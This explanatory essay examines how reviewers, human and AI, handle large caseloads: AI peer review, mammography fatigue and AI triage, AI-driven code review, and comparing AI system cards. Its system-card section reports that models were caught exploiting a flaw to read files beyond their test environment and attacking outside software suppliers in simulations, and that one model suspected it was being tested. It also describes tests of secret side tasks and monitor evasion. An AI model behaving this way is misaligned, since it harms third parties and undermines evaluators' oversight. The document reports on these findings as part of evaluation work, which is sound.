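All three AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often significant. Only GPT-5.2 did better than the best human by a statistically significant margin on the combined measure. The limit of five criticisms may have helped the AI reviewers by letting them leave out weaker points, while human reviews contained 8.8 on average. Two scientists judging the same criticism agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct, but only 60% of the time on whether it was significant.

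In their comments, the scientists most often complained that AI reviewers criticised practices that are normal in a field. One AI reviewer objected that a particle-physics paper didn't release enough material for outsiders to reproduce it, although the laboratory keeps such material internally. AI reviewers also claimed that information was missing when the paper contained it. They were better than people at tedious checks, such as comparing a paper's equations with its code. One scientist admitted that they don't usually do this because it takes so long.

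When two people reviewed the same paper, only 25.8% of one person's criticisms also appeared in the other's review. An AI reviewer raised a similar share of a person's criticisms, 27.1%. Of the AI reviewers' own criticisms, 26% matched nothing in any human review, and about 82% of these were correct.

AI reviewers were much more likely to repeat each other than people were. Kim and colleagues paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper. The two criticisms made the same point about the same part of the paper in about 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers, about 3% of pairs from two people, and 5% of pairs from an AI reviewer and a person. Replacing one person on a panel with one AI reviewer would therefore barely reduce the variety of criticisms.

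Overlap between AI reviewers reduces what each extra one adds. Some overlap is natural because certain faults are easy to spot. In a closely related estimate, one AI reviewer found 26.9% of the human reviewers' criticisms and missed 73.1%. If three AI reviewers found criticisms independently at that rate, all three would miss 0.731³ = 39% of them, so together they would find 61%. The three different AI reviewers actually found 46%, about as many as two independent reviewers would.

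The same problem affects average scores. The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that reviewers' errors are independent. If the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of c, the reliability of their average becomes

R = r / (r + (1 − r)·(c + (1 − c)/k))

When c is zero, this is the original formula. When c is above zero, adding reviewers does not remove the errors they share. Suppose r is 0.3 and c is 0.5. Three AI reviewers then have a reliability of 0.39 and eight have 0.43. Adding more cannot raise it above 0.46, the reliability of two independent people. Kim and colleagues measured overlap between criticisms, not between errors in scores, so the real value of c could be quite different.

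Shared errors also make a panel look more reliable than it is. In this example, the scores of any two AI reviewers would correlate at 0.65, because both scores reflect the paper's quality and the reviewers share half of their errors. Someone who mistook 0.65 for r would calculate a reliability of 0.85 for three reviewers, more than twice the true value.

Newer models haven't clearly solved these problems. On a test that Kim and colleagues built from the same study, later versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini scored no better than the versions in the original experiment. The test rewards AI reviewers for finding the valid points that people had made, so it may undervalue useful new ones.

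An organisation could get a different perspective by adding one AI reviewer to a human panel, but a second or third would mostly repeat criticisms it already has. Someone still has to check each criticism. The 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging criticisms, about seven minutes on each, including the second opinions. At that pace, checking five criticisms from one AI reviewer would take a little over half an hour per report, or about 12 hours for 20 reports.

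## Large caseloads: breast screening and code review

Conference reviewers read a handful of papers each, but people who read mammograms (breast X-rays) for England's screening programme must examine those of at least 5,000 women a year. Later diagnoses reveal many of the cancers they missed, so researchers can check whether accuracy falls during a long run of cases. Screening readers can examine the mammograms of 200 women in one session with little loss of accuracy, though they become less willing to call a mammogram suspicious. Code reviewers who had twice as many changes to review examined a smaller share of them.

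### A trial of reading order

Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested for fatigue by changing the order in which readers examined mammograms. In England, two readers examine every woman's mammograms, in batches of about 35 women. If both start at the same end of a batch and tire as they read, neither is fresh for the last few women. If they start at opposite ends, one reader is fresh at each end, so the pair should miss fewer cancers.

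The trial ran for a year at 46 screening centres, with 360 readers and 1,194,147 women. Software randomly assigned the two readers of each batch to work in the same order or in opposite orders. In some same-order batches both readers worked backwards, so a reader going backwards couldn't tell which group the batch belonged to.

Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they read the cases in opposite orders and 0.87% when they read them in the same order. The recall rate (the share of women called back for further tests) and the rate of disagreement between readers were also almost identical. Based on earlier records from eight centres, the researchers had expected to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.02 to 0.04 points, so a gain that large is unlikely. For 13% of the women in the opposite-order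 group, the reading didn't go as planned, which would slightly weaken any effect.

The result surprised the researchers because it contradicted decades of work on the vigilance decrement, a fall in detection as people spend longer on a task. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to Second World War radar operators, who detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. Hundreds of studies followed, but the researchers found only four of people doing real work, and those four had mixed results.

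Screening differs from those experiments in several ways. A mammogram stays in view until the reader has finished with it, unlike a signal on a radar screen, which disappears. Readers also choose when to rest, and they know that a mistake could be fatal. The batches may also have been too short, since 40 cases take 20 to 30 minutes and the decrement usually takes 25 to 35 minutes to develop fully.

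### What changes over a long session

The 2024 analysis used the same trial to study longer sessions. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues combined batches that a reader had examined without a break of at least 20 minutes, and also counted cancers diagnosed within three years of screening. They found no significant fall in detection over 200 women in a row. The average reading time fell from 74 to 55 seconds per woman, and the recall rate fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mainly because readers raised fewer false alarms. Readers chose how long to work, so this evidence is observational, but the pattern also appeared when the researchers compared sessions of similar length and when the software reversed the order.

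A small fall in detection is still possible. The odds of finding a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 for every five extra women. Over 200 women, that compounds to 0.998⁴⁰ = 0.92, or about 8% lower odds, with a confidence interval from 21% lower to 3% higher.

A Norwegian study that did report a decline may therefore be compatible with the English one. *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists. In the table, sensitivity is the share of cancers that a reader flagged, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader cleared.

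| Position in the session | Cancers flagged per 1,000 readings | Sensitivity | False alarms | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 4.0 | 88.6% | 5.4% | 94.8% |
| 60th | 3.9 | 87.7% | 4.9% | 95.2% |
| 150th | 3.7 | 85.9% | 4.3% | 95.9% |
| 300th | 3.4 | 82.4% | 3.3% | 96.8% |

These figures leave out cancers that both readers missed. They could also reflect the order of the cases. Cancers were unusually common in the first three positions, probably because colleagues had alerted readers to suspicious cases. Backmann and colleagues excluded those positions from the estimates, but milder sorting later in a session would also look like fatigue.

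Readers in Norway missed more cancers as a session went on, but they also raised fewer false alarms. Signal detection theory can show whether they were losing skill or just becoming more cautious about flagging. It measures the ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue as

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For the Norwegian readers, d′ is about 2.8 at the 10th position and still about 2.8 at the 300th. They could apparently tell the difference as well as before, but needed stronger evidence before they flagged a case. They also read faster, and the median time fell from 35 seconds at the 10th position to 23 at the 150th. Backmann and colleagues estimate that speed accounts for 17% of the fall in cancers found.

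Per 1,000 readings, readers detect 0.3 fewer cancers and raise 11 fewer false alarms at the 150th position than at the 10th. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In checking an AI system for dangerous behaviour, a miss could be so much worse than a false alarm that the same shift would do more harm than good.

Reviewers also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 cancers and 50 healthy cases to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read only those 100 cases, half of which were cancers, they missed 12%. One explanation is that people searching for something rare give up sooner and need more evidence before they report it.

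A reviewer who reads 1,000 transcripts to find one dangerous answer faces the same problem. Airports routinely add simulated threats to the images that baggage screeners see. An organisation could likewise plant known faults among the outputs it asks reviewers to check, and would at least learn how many of them the reviewers miss.

The number of cases a person can handle in a row also depends on how demanding each one is. In a study of 22 baggage screeners that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite, vigilance fell over time only when images arrived at a high rate. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* found that overall accuracy tended to worsen when readers examined more than 50 scans in one batch, perhaps because each MRI scan contains more images than a mammogram. An evaluation report takes hours to review and requires reasoning about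 an argument, so 200 in a row would be far too many, but the screening evidence doesn't establish what the limit should be.

### The influence of the previous case

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, found a different effect of order, a tendency to avoid making the same decision twice in a row. American asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted it in the previous case. Baseball umpires were about 1.5 points less likely to call a strike after calling one, and ball-tracking cameras showed that these were mistakes. Loan officers in an experiment also tended to alternate between approvals and rejections, especially when they had little financial incentive to be accurate.

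The researchers think people expect good and bad cases to alternate more often than they would by chance. They can't rule out a contrast effect, in which an ordinary case looks worse after a strong one. Either would be a problem for a reviewer who scores AI systems one after another. If all reviewers read the systems in the same order, they may all mark down the same system because of what came before it, and averaging their scores won't remove the error. Giving each reviewer a different random order would spread the effect across the systems.

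*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) reported a much larger effect in 1,112 rulings by eight judges on Israeli parole boards. The share of rulings in favour of the prisoner fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a food break. Many people took this as proof that tired or hungry judges refuse parole.

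But the order of the cases wasn't random. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, reported that prisoners without lawyers usually came last before a break, and that they were less likely to get parole anyway. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they controlled for legal representation. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, pointed out that favourable rulings take longer. A judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break would therefore produce part of the drop without being tired.

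The parole study is weak evidence for a fatigue effect, especially one of that size. The English screening trial is more informative because software changed the order at random and later tests showed who had cancer.

### Giving fewer scans a second reader

Software can also reduce the number of cases people have to read. The Swedish MASAI trial tested this in breast screening, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports its latest results. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the trial randomly assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI and 52,872 to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every scan.

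In the AI group, software first gave each scan a risk score. One radiologist read the lower-risk scans and two read the higher-risk ones. According to Lund University, the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

This cut the number of readings by 44%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. If a share h of scans gets two readings and the rest get one, the average is 1 + h readings per scan instead of 2, a reduction of (1 − h)/2. A 44% reduction means about 12% of scans got two readings. The reduction can't exceed 50% as long as a person reads every scan.

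Reading time may fall by less than 44% if the high-risk scans take longer to read. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* reports that Norwegian radiologists spent an average of 41 seconds per reading. Two readings for each of the study's 219,242 examinations took about 5,000 hours, so a 44% cut would save a fairly modest 2,200 hours or so.

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers at screening without more false positives. The number of interval cancers is a better test of safety. Gommers and colleagues define these as cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which works out to about 82 and 93 women.

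The trial supports the claim it was designed to test, that AI-supported screening is not appreciably worse. It does not establish a benefit, because with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Some coverage still presented the result as a benefit. ecancer, for example, wrote that AI-supported screening reduces diagnoses in the following years by 12%.

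Epocrates reports that sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. These rates imply that radiologists found about 340 cancers at screening with AI and 260 without it. Random assignment should give both groups a similar number of cancers, but the AI group had about 80 more found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Every extra cancer found raises the measured sensitivity, but many were probably cancers that the standard procedure would find in a later round. Some might never have caused symptoms, in which case detecting them leads to treatment without benefit.

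### When the software is wrong

MASAI measured how well radiologists and software did together, but not what radiologists do when the software makes a mistake, which is when automation bias matters. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to score mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

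| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Ten correct suggestions in a row may have encouraged the radiologists to trust the system. The researchers counted only the exact category as correct, so a wrong category didn't necessarily mean a missed cancer.

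Automation bias is compatible with the MASAI results because a tool that is usually right can improve the average result even if people follow it too readily. The harm falls on the few cases the tool gets wrong: in MASAI, if a cancer got a low risk score, only one person read the scan instead of two.

An organisation that uses an AI tool to screen evaluation reports would take the same risk without being able to check the outcome in the same way. Swedish researchers could count interval cancers after two years, but nobody keeps a register of the serious faults that reviewers of AI systems overlook.

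### Twice as much code to review

In software companies, AI tools have increased the amount of work to review. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally checks before merging it into the shared code. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

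| | Before the AI push | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests per active developer rose to 2.09 times the earlier level. The company's total volume rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month in both periods, which suggests that each person examined about as many changes closely as before. The total number of closely examined changes rose, largely because the company had more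 reviewers, but by much less than the volume of code.

The percentages understate the increase in code merged without human review, because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 afterwards, and the number with no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

Reviewers treated AI-written changes at least as carefully as others. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review and received about 9% more comments. They also took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. People reviewed about 2.4 times as many changes as before, but the company kept up mainly by letting automated review replace human review for a growing share of changes. Among the changes that people commented on, the slowest tenth took at least about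 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before volume surged.

This was a single company with unlimited AI budgets that it was keen to use, but public code shows signs of the same problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that work on AI. AI-written pull requests were less likely to get a human review than others, typically by 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so it may come from a few people who submit a lot. Comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of pull request.

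*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of the pull requests that AI agents wrote for popular open-source projects had no recorded review. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged pull requests written by people with AI help had no review or comment from anyone else. Someone may read a change without leaving a review or comment, so these figures are upper limits on the share that nobody checked.

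### What flat revert rates can show

He and colleagues looked for signs that thinner review had let more faults through. The merge rate drifted down from 91% to 85%, which they describe as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

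The revert rate is a much weaker measure of how good the reviews were. The number of faults that reach the shared code depends on how many faults developers submit as well as how many of them reviewers catch. Suppose 10% of changes have a serious fault and reviewers stop 70% of those. The faulty changes that get through then equal 3% of all submissions. If better tools cut the fault rate to 6% but hurried reviewers stop only half of the faulty changes, the figure is still 3%. The revert rate would stay the same even though review had become much worse.

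Developers also have to notice a fault before they can revert the change that caused it. They will usually notice within hours if a change breaks the product, but a security hole or badly organised code can go unnoticed for months, particularly if nobody has read the code. Developers fix some faults later instead of reverting the change. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones.

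Another possible explanation is that the earlier reviews prevented few reverts. A reviewer who approves a small, safe change without comment may add little, and automated review could replace that approval without much loss. The company's data don't show whether this explanation or one of the more worrying ones is correct.

He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can be merged without human review, and to track what people no longer read. Gəruslu suggests requiring a senior engineer's review for AI-written code that affects security or the overall design. Both policies would make the choice of what to skip more deliberate, as the risk score did in MASAI.

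Companies could also estimate how many faults they miss by thoroughly reviewing a random sample of the unreviewed changes. If reviewers check 300 changes and find no serious fault, the true rate of serious faults among the unreviewed changes is probably below 1%, provided that the reviewers can recognise such faults. Planting a few known faults in the sample would test whether they can.

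## Reading and comparing system cards

An organisation choosing between models will probably start with their system cards, in which developers report each model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Reading a full set takes most of a working week, and many of the scores still can't be compared. Sampling works for code because each change is short and separate, but a system card is one long document, and a score on one page often depends on conditions described on another.

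### Over two hours per card

In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) counted about 476,000 words across 22 model and system cards. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words.

These two figures can't describe the same set of documents, because 22 cards averaging 30,700 words would total about 675,000 words, and the actual average across the 22 is only 21,600. The 22 probably include shorter documents that developers call model cards, which are excluded from the higher average. In that case, at most 15 of the 22 are system cards, because 16 averaging 30,700 words would exceed the total. If there were 14, the other eight would average about 5,800 words.

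Anthropic's cards are the longest on average. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, the website for the same project, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card at 28,000 words. That is OpenAI's longest card in the collection, but it is shorter than the average system card.

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at 238 words a minute. The table applies that speed to the system cards.

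| Material | Words | Time to read once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra card | 28,000 | 1 hour 58 minutes |
| Average system card | 30,700 | 2 hours 9 minutes |
| Six average system cards | 184,200 | 12 hours 54 minutes |
| All 22 cards | 476,000 | 33 hours 20 minutes |

A reviewer with 35 hours could therefore read all 22 cards once and have less than two hours left to check or compare anything. Most people read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words a minute, so an average system card would take a slower reader almost three hours. Technical text full of tables and charts would probably take even longer.

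Page counts show a similar pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has at least 210 pages, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has at least 193. Anthropic published them less than six weeks apart. OpenAI's Astra card is a web page without page numbers, so its length is easier to compare in words. According to Workroom Productions (2026), which discusses the cards for an audience of software testers, Anthropic's June 2024 card for Claude 3.5 had only six pages of assessment.

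A shorter card saves time but gives a reviewer less to check. After reading two of Anthropic's cards, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long analyses of them, called OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 "stingy" in his post *GPT 5.5*. In his post *Claude Opus 4.5*, he contrasted Anthropic's 150 pages with Google's brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro, and complained that both companies described some tests without giving the results.

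### Why the scores don't line up

Developers often run different tests. Campsie and colleagues found that some system cards report dozens of quantitative results and others only a few. When two developers use the same test, they may use different versions, give their models different tools, or allow different amounts of reasoning before the models answer.

These conditions can matter more than the choice of model. The table shows differences that Anthropic reports in the Fable 5.1 card. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards that block some requests.

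| Condition that differs | Test | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the safeguards | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (technical work on a command line) | 55.8% for Fable 5.1, 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 |
| Tools | Chartography (reading specialised charts) | 42.6% without tools, 86.2% with them |
| Scoring rule | Legal Agent Benchmark | 19% if a task must meet every criterion, 91% of individual criteria met |
| Choice of model as grader | DRACO (research questions) | a shift of 10 to 25 points |

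OfficeQA Pro tests reasoning over old US Treasury documents. Anthropic gave its models the documents as extracted text and measured 67.1% for Mythos 5, the version of Claude Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. Databricks, which created the test, ran Claude Fable 5 on images of the documents and got 57.9%. That 9.2-point gap is much larger than the 2.1 points by which the later Fable 5.1 beat Opus 5. A reviewer who took one model's score from Anthropic and another's from Databricks could easily mistake the difference in format for a difference in ability.

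Even two cards from the same developer may not be comparable. The maintainers of OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, corrected some of its tasks over the summer. Anthropic reran Opus 5 on the corrected version and warned readers not to compare the new results with those in the Opus 5 card. At least seven tests in the July card's table of contents, including SWE-bench Verified and BrowseComp, are missing from the September one.

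Developers often replace tests because their models have nearly reached the maximum score. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, Fable 5.1 scored 97.5%, its predecessor 98.5% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 96.5%. Such small gaps are hard to interpret. If a test has 200 independent questions and two models each have a 97% chance of answering any one correctly, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 1.7 points, so they could easily finish two points apart by chance. Harder tests separate the models again, but as Campsie and colleagues point out, the new scores can't be compared with those of earlier releases.

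Scores can also change after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists corrections made to scores in the two weeks after its release. In its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic replaced a chart that showed ARC-AGI-1 results from the wrong set of questions. A reviewer should therefore record the date of each figure as well as its source.

### Two cards from the same week

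Anthropic published the Fable 5.1 card on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) two days later. At least five tests appear in both cards, but only two of them measure the same thing in both.

| Test | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional (conversations with clinicians) | 74.2 raw, 62.1 adjusted for length | 68.2 raw, 64.7 adjusted |
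| HealthBench (health conversations) | 66.7 raw, 60 adjusted | 56.9 raw, 58.3 adjusted |
| ExploitGym (attacks on known software flaws) | number of successful attacks within two or six hours | behaviour on the hardest tasks, with a forbidden shortcut added |
| SHADE-Arena (secret side tasks) | ability to evade safeguards | how well a monitor can tell what the model did |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 60.9% correct without tools, 65.0% with them | questions used to test whether the model can control its written reasoning |

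On HealthBench Professional, Fable 5.1 is ahead on the raw score and Astra is ahead after the adjustment for length. OpenAI makes this adjustment because longer answers have more chances to satisfy the grading criteria. It deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000:

adjusted score = raw score − 1.47 × (length − 2,000) / 500

Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so it loses about 3.5 points for length. Fable 5.1 loses 12.1 points. Anthropic refers to the same published method, which suggests it applied the same rate. If so, Fable 5.1's answers averaged about 6,100 characters, nearly twice the length of Astra's.

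Which model ranks higher depends on the size of the penalty. They would tie at about 1.02 points per 500 characters, with Fable 5.1 ahead below that rate and Astra ahead above it. A hospital that wants thorough answers could reasonably prefer Fable 5.1, while one whose doctors have only a minute to read each answer might prefer Astra.

Other differences make even this comparison uncertain. Anthropic used its own Claude Opus 4.8 as the grader and averaged five trials, with Fable's safeguards switched on. OpenAI doesn't name its grader in the section on these tests. The adjusted scores are only 2.6 points apart, and on DRACO the choice of grader alone could shift a score by at least 10 points. OpenAI also corrected Astra's HealthBench figures on 22 September because it had configured the test wrongly, so anyone who compared the cards in the first 19 days used the wrong numbers.

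ExploitGym is more misleading, because the two developers used it for different purposes. Anthropic counted how many of 869 software flaws its model could exploit. OpenAI took some of the hardest tasks and added a second target that the model was not supposed to attack, to see whether it would cheat. Astra never attacked that target, and solved 1.3% of the tasks legitimately. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives Astra 42.4% on ExploitGym. The two figures are compatible if the higher one covers the ordinary test, but a reader who saw only the 1.3% would get a very different impression of the model from one who saw only the 42.4%.

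The same article gives Astra 100% on ExploitBench, a related test, without explaining what the percentage measures. Anthropic reports three measures for that test, including the share of runs with a complete attack and the average number of stages reached. Mythos 5.1 carried out a complete attack in 222 of 410 runs (54%). When it worked without prompts to continue, it reached an average of 11.8 of the 16 stages (about 74%). Astra's 100% might refer to either of these measures or to something else.

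### Joint and separate evaluation

Reading cards side by side changes how much weight each piece of evidence gets. Christopher Hsee showed this effect in *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996) by asking people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered $27 for the larger dictionary and $19 for the smaller, but people who saw only one offered $20 for the larger and $24 for the smaller.

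Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone can see that a torn cover is a fault. When people see both dictionaries together, they can easily judge the number of entries, so they give it more weight.

A reviewer who reads only Anthropic's card can't easily tell whether a score of 62.1 on HealthBench Professional is good, but will notice that outside testers caught Mythos 5.1 exploiting a flaw to read files beyond its test environment. Astra's card provides a score to compare it with. This helps if both models were tested under the same conditions, but if they weren't, as with ExploitGym, the reviewer may give weight to a difference that has nothing to do with the models.

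Reading system cards separately may also disadvantage thorough developers. In *Less Is Better* (1998), Hsee asked people to value either a set of 24 intact pieces of crockery or a set of 40 that included the same 24, seven more intact pieces and nine broken ones. People who saw only the smaller set offered about $33, while those who saw only the larger offered about $23. People who saw both offered slightly more for the larger. Similarly, a card that reports many tests and a few bad results could make a worse impression than one that reports little, even if the fuller card gives more reassurance overall.

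People also give more weight to attributes that all the options share. Slovic and MacPhillamy (1974), in *Dimensional Commensurability and Cue Utilization in Comparative Judgment*, asked participants which of two students would get better college grades. Both students had a score on one shared test, and each also had a score on a test that the other hadn't taken. Participants gave the shared test more weight, and most didn't realise they had done so.

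The easiest shared figures to compare in the two September cards are about health, so a software company might let HealthBench influence its decision even though it does no medical work. A test in OpenAI's card by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, would be more relevant to the company. The institute gave Astra hard security tasks in a simulation, and in 60 of 499 runs Astra attacked outside software suppliers that weren't part of the task. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs. A reviewer might leave this result out of a comparison table because there is no equivalent for Fable 5.1.

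A lack of shared attributes can also limit how many options people handle well. Gourville and Soman (2005), in *Overchoice and Assortment Type*, found that adding versions of a product helped a brand when the versions differed on a single attribute, such as size, but hurt it when each version had its own distinct features, so that choosing one meant giving up another's. The study looked at consumer choices, but system cards with different tests create a similar problem, in addition to the overload from many attributes.

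Setting priorities before anyone opens the documents may protect against choice overload, and it should reduce these effects too. If a card lacks evidence that the organisation needs, the reviewer should mark the cell as unknown, then ask the developer for it or run the test themselves.

### Common standards and independent tests

A reporting standard lists the details developers should publish about each test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed one in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts and produced a three-page template where developers report details such as how they built and graded the test and how hard they tried to bring out the model's full ability.

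A standard like this makes differences in test conditions visible but doesn't remove them. If one developer tests its model with tools and another tests without them, comparing the results is still unfair, even if both reports follow STREAM perfectly. The proposal is also based on expert judgement, not on an experiment showing that readers make better decisions with the template.

The length adjustment on HealthBench Professional shows how a shared method can help readers compare system cards. OpenAI published a formula and Anthropic used it, so readers can compare the scores with and without the adjustment and work out why the ranking changes. If each developer had invented its own adjustment, readers couldn't use the adjusted scores to compare models from different developers.

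Transparency indexes compare how much developers disclose. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) reported in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although they also changed which companies they scored and some of the criteria. An index can help a reviewer spot missing information, but a company could score well by describing a dangerous model in detail.

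A more direct remedy is for one outside group to test every model in the same way, which makes the scores easier to compare than those each developer measures for itself. Anthropic's card includes some results of this kind. The company Proximal ran its own set of very long software tasks, FrontierSWE v2, with the same setup for each model. Fable 5.1 scored 0.57 out of 1, Opus 5 scored 0.52 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.32.

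A single setup can still suit some models better than others. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% on an interactive reasoning test with the standard software, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing long tasks. The lower score is better for comparing models under equal conditions, but the higher one may be closer to what a customer using OpenAI's software would get.

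### Digests and AI summaries

Independent digests give reviewers a second opinion, but they don't always save time. Campsie and colleagues, for example, describe Mowshowitz's analyses as often book-length. Reviewers who rely on the same digest may also repeat its errors.

Campsie and colleagues took the opposite approach and condensed each model's evidence onto a card the size of a trading card. The set on their website has since grown to 28. These make it easy to see which models exist and what each is known for, but the project was a design exercise and didn't test whether the cards help readers choose better models.

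AI summaries are fast, but they tend to state claims more broadly than the original text does. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Some of the models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek, overgeneralised in between 26% and 73% of cases. AI summaries were also nearly five times as likely as human ones to contain overly broad conclusions. Current models are much more capable and may do better, and a system card is a different kind of text. Still, this type of error would be particularly harmful here, because a reviewer who reads "doesn't attack" instead of "no attacks in this test" can't tell that the evidence comes from a single test.

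Checking a summary of a system card can take as long as reading the card. If a summary makes 40 claims, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 40 are right is only 13%. At three minutes a claim, checking them all would take two hours, about the time it takes to read an average card. To save time, the reviewer has to check only the claims that could change the decision. Reading a summary won't reveal what it left out, so the reviewer should also search the card for the most important topics.

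### Do short formats lose the caveats?

Short formats can leave out relevant results. For example, the trading card for Astra on Free Systems' website gives its ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9, but the label beside the number doesn't mention that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software.

Developers' own summaries have the same problem. In the main results table of the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic reports a length-adjusted score of 62.1% on HealthBench Professional without mentioning the adjustment. Fable 5.1 is six points ahead of Astra on raw scores, but a reader who compared the 62.1% with Astra's raw score of 68.2% would conclude that Astra is six points ahead.

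The usual reply is that readers can start with a short summary and follow its references to the full document when the details matter, so the caveats remain available. For example, Anthropic's Transparency Hub condenses the company's system cards, and its table for Claude Opus 4.7 refers readers to section 8 of the full card for test results. Page 199 of the Fable 5.1 card likewise gives both HealthBench Professional scores and explains the adjustment.

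This works only if the summary gives readers a reason to look further. OpenAI opens the Astra card with seven main points, which it also published separately as its *Safety overview*. One is that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. The full card gives the counts, 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol, and adds that Astra's reasoning more often showed signs that it suspected a test (9.6% of tasks compared with 2.8%). The overview mentions this limitation and points to the section that explains it. The limitation doesn't overturn the claim, because Astra still had about 57% fewer of the most serious flags after excluding tasks where either model showed such signs. But none of the seven points mentions the simulated attacks on software suppliers, so a reader who stopped there wouldn't know to look for them.

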